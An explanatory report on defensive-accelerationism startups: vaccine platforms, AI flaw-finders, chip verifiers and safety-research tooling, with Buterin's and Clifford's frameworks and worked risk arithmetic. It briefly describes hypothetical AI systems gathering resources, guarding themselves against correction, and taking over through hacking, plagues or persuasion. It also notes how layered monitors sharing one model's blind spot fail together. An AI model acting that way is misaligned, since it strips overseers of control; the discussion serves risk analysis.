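# Defensive accelerationism startups: vaccine platforms, AI security tools and safety-research tooling as a response to AGI risk

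## What defensive accelerationism is and where the idea came from

Defensive accelerationism is the view that the best way to reduce the risks of powerful technology, above all AI, is to build protective technology faster. Since 2024, founders and investors have tried to build companies around this view. Some work on vaccine platforms, which are reusable methods for designing and making vaccines. Only the part specific to the pathogen changes, so a company facing an unknown virus does not have to start from scratch. Others use AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) in their customers' software. Still others sell tools to the people who build and check AI systems, either for testing what a model can do or for studying what goes on inside it.

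These founders are in a hurry because of the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The stage beyond AGI is superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people. The case for defensive companies usually rests on four dangers: engineered pandemics, AI-driven cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and concentration of power.

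### The four dangers

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, discussed all of these fields in *My techno-optimism* (2023), the essay from which much of the later discussion starts. On pandemics, he argued that the tools had become ordinary. A person could already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and receive the result within five days. Whoever released an artificial plague might never be identified, which weakens the threat of retaliation that helps restrain nuclear powers. AI makes this worse if a capable model can supply the expertise still needed to use the tools.

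AI can also make cyberattacks easier. Hospitals, banks and power grids run on software full of flaws. Attackers need to find only one they can exploit, and an AI model can search far more code than a human hacker can.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not want, and they can no longer correct or stop it. The usual argument for taking this risk seriously is called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so almost any superintelligent system would have a reason to gather resources and guard itself against people. Buterin called this a speculative hypothesis, but one that had survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers, on average, put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10%.

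Concentration of power is the danger that AI will let a few people rule without needing the cooperation of everyone else. Buterin noted that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He feared that the same tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, keep a whole country under control. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and an army of robots would remove that check.

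Guarding against loss of control of AI can conflict with guarding against concentration of power. One obvious way to prevent runaway AI is to put its development under a single trusted body, but people who fear concentration don't want any body to have that much power. Much of the difference between Buterin and other people worried about AI is in how he handles this conflict.

### Differential technology development

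Using protective technology to counter dangerous technology is an old idea. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg traces it to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught besieged cities how to hold out, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. The modern version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the phrase "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002).

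Bostrom argued that if a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban. A leaky ban is often good enough, but one leak could end humanity if the weapon copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom wanted them to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the ones that reduce the danger, which in biology meant vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics. To show how much the order can matter, Sandberg argues that nothing in particular forced people to invent vaccines after long sea voyages began, and that vaccines would have prevented the great pandemics in the Americas if they had come first.

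*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a proposal for governments and research funders. It distinguished safety, defensive and substitute technologies. As co-author Sandberg explains, safety technology modifies the dangerous thing itself, as code locks do on nuclear weapons. Defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the dangerous thing, and substitute technology does the same job with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal. By these definitions, a vaccine or a software patch is defensive technology in relation to AI, while tools for AI safety research are safety technology because they are meant to change the AI.

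Sandberg's best evidence that people can speed up a chosen technology is solar power. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a tenth (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Early public support paid for modules while they were still expensive. The example is encouraging, but the fall in price took decades, and people who expect AGI soon think they have less time than that.

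Sandberg also gives a reason the approach suits scattered founders and funders. To stop a risky technology, everyone capable of building it has to hold back, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that somebody misjudges the risk and goes ahead. A protective technology needs only one willing backer, so it can get built even if everyone else misjudges it. He expects the approach to do best where the protective technology acts directly on the danger and where people can agree on whether it works. He expects it to do worse with general-purpose technologies, whose effects nobody can predict well, and AI is among the most general-purpose of these.

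Bostrom proposed slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up the development of protective ones. Startups can carry out only the second half of this plan. That is part of the appeal, since a company that sells something useful makes fewer enemies than a campaign for a ban.

### Buterin's reply to effective accelerationism

The "accelerationism" in "defensive accelerationism" comes from a rival camp. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He argues that thermodynamics favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive ways of doing so. He also argues that markets find uses for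 a new technology better than any regulator can, because regulators work from crude models and suppress the variety that adaptation depends on. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up, even if intelligence ends up leaving biology behind. Verdon gives little argument for why people ought to want what physics favours. The part of his argument that spread was the case for markets over central control, which does not need the physics.

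In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that argued for technology and markets in a similar spirit. Buterin's essay, which Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words, was a reply to it and friendly in places. Buterin agreed that delay does harm, because over the past century better food, sanitation and medicine raised life expectancy more than even the world wars lowered it. He thought regulators had been too slow to approve Covid and malaria vaccines. But he disagreed that the pursuit of profit alone would lead people to develop the right technologies. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate brought in engineers and public money.

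Buterin called the alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defence, but also for decentralisation, democracy and differential. He told readers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, that they could see d/acc as a rebranding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

The extra weight comes from an argument about the offence-defence balance, meaning how cheap and effective attack is compared with protection in a given field. If a computer intrusion costs an attacker a thousand dollars and costs a company a million to prevent, the balance favours offence. Buterin argues that where defence is easy, people are safer and also freer, because they have less need of a powerful protector. For example, Switzerland kept its decentralised government partly because of its mountains, while no one on the open steppe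 could sustain one. These cases are hand-picked. It also matters who holds the defences, since strong ones have served masters as well as free citizens. Buterin conceded this in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), writing that he meant defence like Switzerland's and not like the castles of feudal lords.

### The fields of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. At the large end of the world of atoms is physical defence. It includes missile shields, but he thinks sturdy infrastructure is the more underrated part, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains and not from the blast and radiation. At the microscopic end is biological defence: air filters, far-ultraviolet light against airborne germs, cheap tests, wastewater monitoring and vaccines. He wanted a system that could go from the start of a pandemic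 to a vaccine or similar protection, available worldwide, within a month. People could make it locally and take it without a needle, and anyone could check the published recipe. (His 2025 essay opens with a story of such a system at work in 2042.)

Buterin divides defence in the world of bits into two kinds, depending on whether people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where they can, such as a thief breaking into an online wallet. It includes secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, and cryptography that lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. When the dispute is over whether a claim is true, people often cannot agree on who the attacker is, and Buterin calls protection in these cases information defence. He likes Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across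 the political spectrum approve of it. He admits that several of his examples fit the category loosely, because they help well-meaning people reach agreement and do not protect anyone from an attacker.

This scheme has no separate field for AI safety research tools. Buterin mentioned alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want, but said it lacked economic incentives. Investors who later backed such tools as businesses were betting that these incentives would develop.

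### Why all three parts

The 2025 essay makes the case for combining defence, decentralisation and acceleration by asking what goes wrong without each of them.

People who spread technology widely and quickly, without caring whether it favours defence, may avoid being ruled by one particular group. But wherever attack is easy, they live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. This approach also doesn't address the risk of AI systems disempowering humanity as a whole.

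Buterin objects to putting a central authority in charge of defence because the danger often comes from such authorities. He gives two examples from Covid. Research funded by major governments may have been the source of the pandemic, though this is disputed, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

Giving up on acceleration instead would delay technology that saves lives, and whoever cheated would get ahead unless a very strong government enforced the slowdown. Buterin grants that restraint can work for a while, as it has so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

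Buterin's case depends mostly on his argument against central control, and his evidence that this argument is popular is thin. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI monopolised by one body or delayed by ten years for everyone, and delay won all nine. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that one would expect a cryptocurrency founder's followers to distrust central authorities.

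AI safety researchers raised a different objection, that AGI may come before the defences do. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his first essay, and it led him to consider ways of slowing AI as well. The dispute with e/acc also continues. In April 2026, he and Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast episode from a16z, the investment firm Andreessen co-founded. A month later, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) covered "sanctuary technology", a new phrase for systems that provide safety without taking away people's freedom, which is close to his idea from 2023.

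### Clifford's version

Matt Clifford brought the idea to startup investing. He had spent his career at Entrepreneurs First (EF), which backs talented individuals before they have a company. In 2023 he advised the British government on creating its AI Safety Institute and co-led the negotiations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. After returning to EF, Clifford asked in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024) what the private sector could do to make AI go well, and announced a programme for founders of defensive companies.

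Clifford wrote that people facing a dangerous technology can "blunt the spear", by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield", by building better defences. He calls the second approach def/acc. He argued that better defence is "close to a free lunch" whatever a person thinks of regulation, though he did not claim that technology alone would save anyone. The threats he lists include pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war.

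Clifford quoted Buterin and clearly saw himself as continuing the same project, but he left out Buterin's demand that technology spread power. Some of his questions resemble Buterin's, such as how to preserve human agency in a world of powerful AI. Others focus on the needs of the state, such as what tools governments will need against terrorists with much stronger means of cyberattack. His example of a missing defensive technology was missile defence. Buterin is uneasy about enthusiasm for military technology, because it relies on the assumption that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side.

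A company that sells a secret, proprietary intrusion-detection system to one national government would be a good def/acc company by Clifford's standard if the system works. Buterin's standard makes it doubtful, since citizens cannot inspect the system and the government gains power over them. Balvi, a pandemic-defence fund that Buterin describes in his first essay, requires the projects it supports to be open source, meaning that anyone may inspect and reuse the work. Such a rule would exclude many ordinary startups, and Buterin accepts this. He wrote in 2025 that avoiding central points of control frustrates many business models, so d/acc also needs ways of paying for work that no market will fund.

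Clifford recommended Nielsen's notes alongside Buterin's essay, but Nielsen is less sure that the approach comes without trade-offs. Most technology can be used both to protect and to harm, and many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. Nielsen also worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, dangerous technologies so easy to make that only ignorance of them keeps people safe. If such recipes exist, better defences do not solve the problem. His most practical objection is that markets supply too little safety because it is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run had they made ten times the profit. Clifford's essay does not address this problem, but Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* proposes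 new ways of paying for public goods. In one of them, "deep funding", jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a result, and AI models extend those judgements to projects the jurors did not compare. Buterin also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to pay for better security.

### How startups raise money

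Whether Nielsen's objection is fatal depends partly on how startups get their money. An accelerator (the term is unrelated to accelerationism) gives very young companies cash, advice and introductions over a few months, usually in return for shares. EF begins even earlier. Under the terms Clifford published in 2024, it pays people's living costs for 12 weeks while they look for a co-founder and an idea. If EF then invests, it pays $125,000 for 8% of the company, valuing it at about $1.56 million. It also provides another $125,000 up front for shares to be issued later, and spends another 12 weeks preparing the founders for their seed round.

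A seed round is a young company's first sizeable sale of shares to investors. A smaller pre-seed round may come before it, and a Series A follows if the business looks ready to grow. Much of the money comes from venture capital funds, which expect most of their investments to perform poorly.

In an invented but realistic example, a fund invests $100 million in 25 companies, $4 million each, and hopes to return $300 million. Fifteen companies fail completely, and eight return only the $32 million invested in them. The last two must then bring in $268 million. If the fund owns 10% of each when it sells, they must be worth an average of $1.34 billion. A company certain to be worth $50 million would bring the fund only $5 million, too little to matter much. The fund therefore looks for companies that could become enormous and passes over sound, useful businesses that could not. A defensive company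 whose benefits go mostly to people who never pay for them will have difficulty showing that potential.

Some founders who want to protect their mission register as a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. Directors can then turn down lucrative work that would undermine the purpose with less fear that shareholders will sue them. In Delaware, where many startups register, only shareholders, not the public, can sue to hold directors to the purpose. A venture fund that invests in such a company still needs billion-dollar successes among its investments.

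## Which companies count as defensive

Investors have no official list of defensive companies. Nobody certifies these companies, and any founder can use the label. But an outsider can work out four tests from what Buterin and Clifford have written about what they want.

### Four tests

The most basic test is whether a product helps defenders more than attackers. In *d/acc*, Buterin asks for tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, so that safety does not depend on good people (or good AIs) being in charge. Vaccine platforms are an easy case, and the summary of *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024), an interview by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, gives them as an example of protection that creates no apparent new threat. Encryption is harder to classify because it hides criminals as well as dissidents from the police. Buterin admits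 that some technologies fall on both sides, and that their classification may change over time. He compares "defence" to "freedom", an idea people find useful without agreeing on every case.

Even a purely defensive product may protect something that doesn't deserve it. The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* defines defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo, which covers fire sprinklers as well as city walls. Its best example is research on stopping jailbreaks, the tricks that get an AI model to break its rules. This is ordinary AI safety work, but it would also help a dictator who uses AI models to watch the population, because the people being watched could no longer trick the models.

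The next test is whether the product addresses a threat that advanced AI makes worse. Buterin matches defences to the ways an AI system might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust each other. A company that makes better fire sprinklers would fail this test. Buterin would not insist on it, because he thinks d/acc is a good idea even if fears about AI prove largely unfounded. The test matters here because these companies present themselves as a response to AGI.

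Another test is whether customers would have paid somebody to build the product anyway. If so, a fund for defensive companies has achieved little by backing it. Evaluators call the difference an investment makes its counterfactual effect. The test follows from Buterin's doubts about the profit motive, but it is awkward for startups because they need customers to survive. The companies that pass are mostly those that see demand before others do, or whose backers will accept a lower return.

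The last test, which applies to d/acc but not to def/acc, is whether the product spreads power or concentrates it.

The table applies the tests to eight kinds of company. A "yes" always counts in the company's favour.

| Kind of company | Helps defenders more than attackers? | Addresses a threat AI makes worse? | Would ordinary demand have neglected it? | Spreads power? (d/acc only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
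| Vaccine platform | Yes. It protects people and creates no obvious new weapon. | Yes. AI could help people design pathogens. | Partly. Vaccines for known diseases sell, but few customers pay to prepare for an unknown one. | Depends. An open recipe spreads power, while a secret one keeps it with the maker. |
| DNA-order screening | Yes. It stops people from buying the DNA of dangerous organisms. | Yes. Someone following an AI model's instructions may still need to order DNA. | Mostly. DNA makers bear the cost, and the benefit goes to everyone. | Depends. Shared software is open to all, but a single private gatekeeper would have a lot of power. |
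| AI flaw-finder | Depends. Owners can patch a flaw if they hear of it before attackers do. | Yes. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper. | No. Companies already pay for security testing. | Depends. Free checks of public code help everyone, while a secret stock of flaws helps its holder. |
| Chip-location verifier | Mostly. It exposes smuggled AI chips and is of little use to criminals. | Yes. Limits on dangerous AI are hard to enforce if nobody can find the chips. | Mostly. Demand depends on government rules and philanthropy. | Depends. One government could control it, or several could share it. |
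| Maker of personally owned models | Unclear. A model that serves its owner will serve a swindler too. | Yes. AI could leave a few companies with most of the power. | Partly. People want good assistants, but big AI companies gain from keeping control. | Yes. This is the purpose of the product. |
| Model-testing firm | Mostly. Tests reveal dangerous behaviour, though they can also help developers build stronger models. | Yes. The danger comes from the AI model itself. | Partly. Developers want tests that improve a product more than tests that could delay it. | Depends. A tester who publishes results is a check on developers. |
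| Military drone firm | Disputed. The same drone can stop an invasion or join one. | Yes. Enemies will have AI-guided weapons too. | No. Armed forces already buy drones. | Disputed. Drones help small countries against large ones, and rulers against their own people. |
| Safety-focused frontier laboratory | Disputed. Its models can patch software or attack it. | Yes, but it also adds to the threat. | Mostly no. Customers want better models, though few would pay for its safety research. | Mostly no. A few people control a very powerful system. |

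### Flaws, chips and personal models

Several of the answers depend more on how a company sells its product than on what the product is. According to the University of Cambridge, Hacktron's AI platform tests every change to a customer's code using attackers' techniques. Hacktron has found critical flaws in OAuth2 Proxy, an open-source program that many companies rely on, and has tested the systems of the AI search company Perplexity. It would count as an attacker if it sold the same findings to thieves. Hacktron does poorly on the demand test because it has paying customers, however useful its work is.

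Companies such as Lucid Computing verify where AI chips are. Whether this is defensive depends largely on who can act on the information. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for work on security features built into chips. It listed export controls and international agreements as possible uses, and Buterin sees a large difference between the two. Export controls rest on the assumption that one side is trustworthy and the other isn't, and he would prefer limits that bind everyone equally.

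His own proposal shows what that might involve. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each signed an approval every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none of them, so nobody could exempt their own army or switch off a rival. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold approval and cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. No single government would hold this enormous power, which makes the proposal very different from a company selling location checks to one country's customs service.

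Workshop Labs makes AI models that belong to the individual user. Most people today use models owned by large AI companies, which can change or withdraw them. The case for personal ownership is that people who control the AI they work with are harder to replace or push around. This fits Clifford's interest in human agency and Buterin's preference for AI that extends a person's mind instead of acting alone. Buterin argues that a tool which closely follows its user's intentions would not cause a catastrophe unless the user wanted one.

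*Beyond Defensive Technology* warns that decentralised AI could become a refuge for people trying to get around limits on training powerful models. The size of this risk probably depends on how strong the personal models are. A model that helps an accountant keep clients would not be very dangerous as a weapon, but it may also offer little protection against a large AI company.

### Weapons firms and frontier laboratories

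Weapons firms have a stronger claim to count as defensive under Buterin's theory than he might like. Cheap drones can make a country harder to invade, as Switzerland's mountains do. He told Wiblin that Ukraine, which had almost no navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. He also considered whether making every island impossible to attack would be good.

Buterin is wary of weapons because they outlast the situation their makers had in mind. Someone might join the weapons industry because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that attention has shifted to the war in Gaza. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if superintelligent AI ends in disaster, because they are willing to do frightening things and governments tend to exempt them from safety rules. For physical defence, he is more comfortable with solar power and food production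 that would keep a village going after its supply chains failed.

Clifford is more open to including missile defence. He wrote that Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* would end happily after a few pages if missile defence were better. But a country with an excellent missile shield can also attack with less fear of retaliation. *Beyond Defensive Technology* makes this point about bunkers, which might tempt their owners to start wars, or tempt an enemy to attack before the bunkers are ready. A commenter on the essay suggests calling a technology offensive if it encourages a first strike and defensive if it makes retaliation possible. By that rule, a strong missile shield could be offensive even though it only intercepts missiles.

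A drone firm's claim to be defensive depends largely on its customers. It can promise to sell only to countries under threat, but that promise will be hard to keep if its investors expect rapid growth.

People disagree about whether frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, can make the AI race safer by joining it. Supporters say somebody will build these models anyway, so it is better if careful people are among the leaders. They also say safety researchers need strong models to study, and defenders need them to keep up with attackers. People close to defensive accelerationism have often treated the laboratories as allies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed to take part in Clifford's 2024 programme. Apart Research's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a survey of commercial opportunities, includes Google DeepMind and Anthropic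 among its examples.

Critics answer that even a careful company adds to the competition, and that its successes push the others to hurry. Wiblin found it bizarre that people influenced by effective altruism lead campaigns to pause AI while others with similar ideas work for the companies building it.

Buterin mainly objects to plans to save the world by giving a few people great power and hoping they use it well. He saw OpenAI's non-profit board, which was put in charge to check the pursuit of profit, as another such plan. When the board tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, five people acted on secret information and would not explain themselves until the staff threatened to quit. The employees then sided with Altman.

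An AI company's safety research might do well on all four tests if a separate organisation did it. Whether the whole company counts as defensive depends on how fast AI would have advanced without it, which nobody can test directly.

### Gitcoin's map

The most direct attempt to define what belongs in the field is *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026), from Gitcoin, an organisation that runs funding rounds for open-source software and other public goods. It sorts projects on two axes. The first is Buterin's division between atoms and bits. The second runs from "survive" technologies, which prevent catastrophes, to "thrive" technologies, which help people cooperate and prosper.

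A pandemic detection system belongs under atoms and survive. So does Varro, which makes sensors for airborne pathogens with support from Buterin's fund Balvi. A community land trust belongs under atoms and thrive. Owocki puts MACI under bits and survive. It is a voting system that prevents people from proving how they voted, so nobody can be sure that a bribe has worked. Quadratic funding goes under bits and thrive. It divides a pot of money among projects and gives extra weight to those with many small donors.

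Buterin added the thrive side in his 2025 essay, arguing that the same tools often serve both purposes. For example, small, cheap medical scanners might help treat the effects of a virus and also connect brains to computers. This addition makes the vision more attractive but the definition much looser. It could now include a community land trust, which may do a lot of good without protecting people from much.

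Owocki concluded that digital defences are fairly mature and physical ones are not, even though Balvi and its sister fund Kanro have given out over $400 million. He may well be right, but the map is weak evidence because it collects examples without measuring how well they work, and its digital examples come mostly from the Ethereum world, including Gitcoin's own products. None of the projects Owocki discusses is a company that tests AI models or studies how they work.

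Less than two months later, in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) complained that nobody had mapped the field comprehensively or checked which projects were as defensive as they claimed. He suspected that some were "acceleration wearing a defensive mask". He wanted a third axis for energy and a two-sentence explanation of what attack each project protects against and how. Funders would then ask whether the product works, whether it would still be defensive if it succeeded, and whether it can pay for itself.

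These questions are harder to apply than to list. Owocki notes that someone could use a deepfake detector to make better deepfakes, presumably by adjusting the fakes until they pass. He also calls anti-deepfake technology "legitimately defensive" and says it could support a multi-billion-dollar company. Both statements may be true, but a funder would need to know whether the technology does more to stop deepfakes than to improve them.

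Owocki (2026), in *d/acc Ecosystem*, explains that the evidence is so thin because a successful defence prevents something from happening and may take decades to prove its worth. He suggests judging projects on past results where possible, and paying them afterwards. This suits a security tool with a long record better than a startup that needs money to build its first product.

For now, founders are trusted to follow Buterin's criteria without formal checks. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that the project relies on his followers building only what meets those criteria and giving social approval to others who do the same. Owocki would like a well-connected organisation to vet projects and bring funders together, and says nobody else is positioned to do it. Gitcoin seems to fit that description. Any organisation that both vets projects and raises money for them would itself need to be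 vetted.

### What investors ask for

There is no shared standard for what makes a company defensive, so in practice the term covers whatever investors say they will fund. Seldon is an accelerator in San Francisco whose first group of startups included Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. In *Build the Future of AI Safety*, Seldon asked for systems to deploy AGI, monitoring and oversight, new designs for security and control, ways to check that robots behave as intended, and technologies that prepare society for AI, a category that could include almost anything.

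For the second group, Seldon wanted companies working on formal verification (mathematical proof that software does what it should), controls on computing power, interpretability, supply chains, AI insurance and the protection of civilian infrastructure, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*.

Halcyon Futures, which makes grants and investments and helps start new organisations, has a broader list than Seldon. The list appears in MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, which invites fellows of the MATS research programme to build products and organisations. Like Seldon's, it includes interpretability and protection for critical infrastructure, but it also has a full section on biology, with DNA screening, drugs that work against many pathogens, germ-killing ultraviolet light and better protective equipment. A vaccine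 platform would fit easily on Halcyon's list but only loosely on Seldon's, under preparing society for AI.

Halcyon's list also includes things that are hardly defensive products, such as recruiting for AI safety organisations and research on whether AI systems are conscious. Neither investor asks for missile defence or military drones, or requires companies to spread power. Halcyon wants to protect the weights of AI models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft. Preventing theft keeps the weights away from criminals and hostile states, but also leaves them in the hands of the companies that own them.

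Other lists have different priorities. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* asks for AI tools that find software flaws and for decentralised AI and computing, which brings it closer to Buterin's position. *Build an Aligned AI Future*, from the venture investor Fifty Years, calls for a "mission control" for groups of AI agents and treats keeping their computing costs down as an oversight problem. Customers would surely pay for that, but it would also make large groups of agents cheaper to run, which is odd for a safety product.

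A company can also stop counting as defensive after it raises money. Seldon Labs lists drift away from safety-critical problems among the most likely ways its second programme could fail, and says this would produce competent companies with less impact.

### Strict and loose counts

All eight kinds of company in the table address a threat that AI makes worse, so they all count if that is the only test. None has a clear yes in every column. If "mostly" is good enough and power doesn't matter, as in def/acc, DNA-order screening and chip-location verifiers qualify, while vaccine platforms narrowly miss because they already have some ordinary customers. Clifford's wording has become looser over the years. He now describes the 2024 programme on his website as being for companies that "make a future with powerful AI go well", which most frontier laboratories would say about themselves.

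The choice of definition affects the funding total even more than the number of companies. Apart Research contrasted $250 million for AI safety with more than $67 billion a year for AI development. A commenter pointed out that the larger figure probably included a lot of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and Apart Research agreed. If 5% of it went to such work, that would be $3.35 billion, over 13 times the figure for safety.

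Apart Research's examples included CrowdStrike and Darktrace, two established cybersecurity companies, and the industrial group Siemens. CrowdStrike has annual revenue in the billions of dollars, while the startups in Seldon's first group had raised a little over $10 million in total when Seldon sought funding for its second. Claims that billions are going into defensive technology may therefore include companies like CrowdStrike, which would have found customers without defensive accelerationism.

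## How a defensive product could reduce the risk from advanced AI

A defensive company lowers the risk from advanced AI only if its product works and enough people are using it by the time attackers can use the capability it protects against. Founders have less control over timing and adoption than over whether the product works.

### The exposed period

Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in a few expensive AI models. Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that they then spread because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Someone who wants help making smallpox in a garage can therefore wait for a cheap model that is good enough.

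This makes it hard to keep dangerous AI away from attackers for good. Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium, which is rare and hard to make. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has still taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil of a large plot were enough and inspectors had to watch every landowner.

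Her alternative is to use the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Preparing a defence takes longer than inventing it, because somebody has to build it, sell it, install it and keep it up to date. Moulange (2025) writes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that "the tool isn't the defence". He criticises papers that promise an AI tool will speed up vaccine development. The researchers put their code online, but often nobody has asked whether vaccine developers want it or could get it working in less than a month. He thinks businesses are more likely to get this right because customers start paying only when a product is useful to them. This is a good argument for startups, but it has limits. Moulange also notes that GlaxoSmithKline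 spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine, then more or less shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

The exposed period starts when attackers can use a capability and ends when most targets have a defence against it. If the defence is in place first, there is no exposed period.

Suppose a leading AI model becomes able to break into a common type of hospital software in month 0. An open model can do the same in month 12, and criminals have working attacks by month 18. A founder who starts in month 0 needs nine months to build a defensive product, six to win the first customers and fifteen more to reach most hospitals, so most hospitals aren't protected until month 30, a year after the attacks become available. If a good forecast lets the founder start six months earlier, that gap falls to six months. If the open model's developer also delays its release by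 six months, the product reaches most hospitals by the time criminals have working attacks.

Toner supports both better forecasts and modest delays. She praises AI companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons, and thinks the buffer has already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. Moulange also proposes giving defenders the newest models first. He wrote in October 2025 that many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company.

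Much of the work can remain after someone invents a defence. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography because of new advances in breaking existing systems. The replacement was already available, but much of the internet had not yet adopted it.

### Reach and quality

A simple formula helps in comparing defences:

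expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Screening DNA orders and catching attackers reduce the number of attempted attacks. Patching software lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while backups and vaccines limit the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and remedying their effects. The paper recommends adaptation partly because controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as more developers can build them.

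In the same invented example, criminals try to break into 200 of 1,000 hospitals each year, once each. An attempt on an unprotected hospital has a 10% chance of success, and each success does $20 million of damage. If no hospital is protected, the expected damage is 200 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $400 million a year.

One hypothetical company sells a product that stops 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it reaches only 30% of hospitals in time. Another company's product stops only 50% but reaches 90% of hospitals in time.

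| Defence | Yearly harm if attackers choose hospitals at random | Yearly harm if attackers choose unprotected hospitals first |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | $400 million |
| Excellent product, 30% of hospitals | $286 million | $400 million |
| Mediocre product, 90% of hospitals | $220 million | $300 million |

If attackers choose hospitals at random, a product that prevents 95% of the harm where it is installed and reaches 30% of hospitals prevents 28.5% of the total harm (0.95 × 0.3). A product that is only 50% effective but reaches 90% of hospitals prevents 45% (0.5 × 0.9). The more effective product would have to reach about 47% of hospitals to do as well.

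The difference is larger if attackers can tell who has protection. The excellent product leaves 700 hospitals unprotected, so attackers can aim all 200 attempts at those, and the total harm doesn't fall. The mediocre product leaves only 100 unprotected, so attackers have to aim the other 100 attempts at protected hospitals, where each has a 5% chance of success. The expected number of successes then falls from 20 to 15. The excellent product is still a good purchase for the hospitals that have it, so a company's sales can be a poor measure of how much it has reduced the total risk.

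The formula works best for frequent attacks with limited damage. Estimates for engineered pandemics are much less reliable. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, raising its yearly chance from 1% to 2% adds $100 billion to the expected yearly harm, and nobody can measure the chance well enough to tell 1% from 2%. Even for cyberattacks, measurement is only beginning. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2025) praised a project that is still compiling its catalogue of threat, vulnerability and consequence indicators.

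### Several layers

No product stops every attack, so defenders use several. Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, and each stops 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, meaning an attack that gets past one has no better chance than usual against the next, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

But suppose all three layers rely on the same AI model to recognise attacks, and 5% of attacks get past every layer by exploiting a blind spot in that model. Each layer may still stop 90% of attacks when a buyer tests it alone, but together they let through about 5%, 50 times as many as before. If the layers fail on exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third layers stop no additional attacks.

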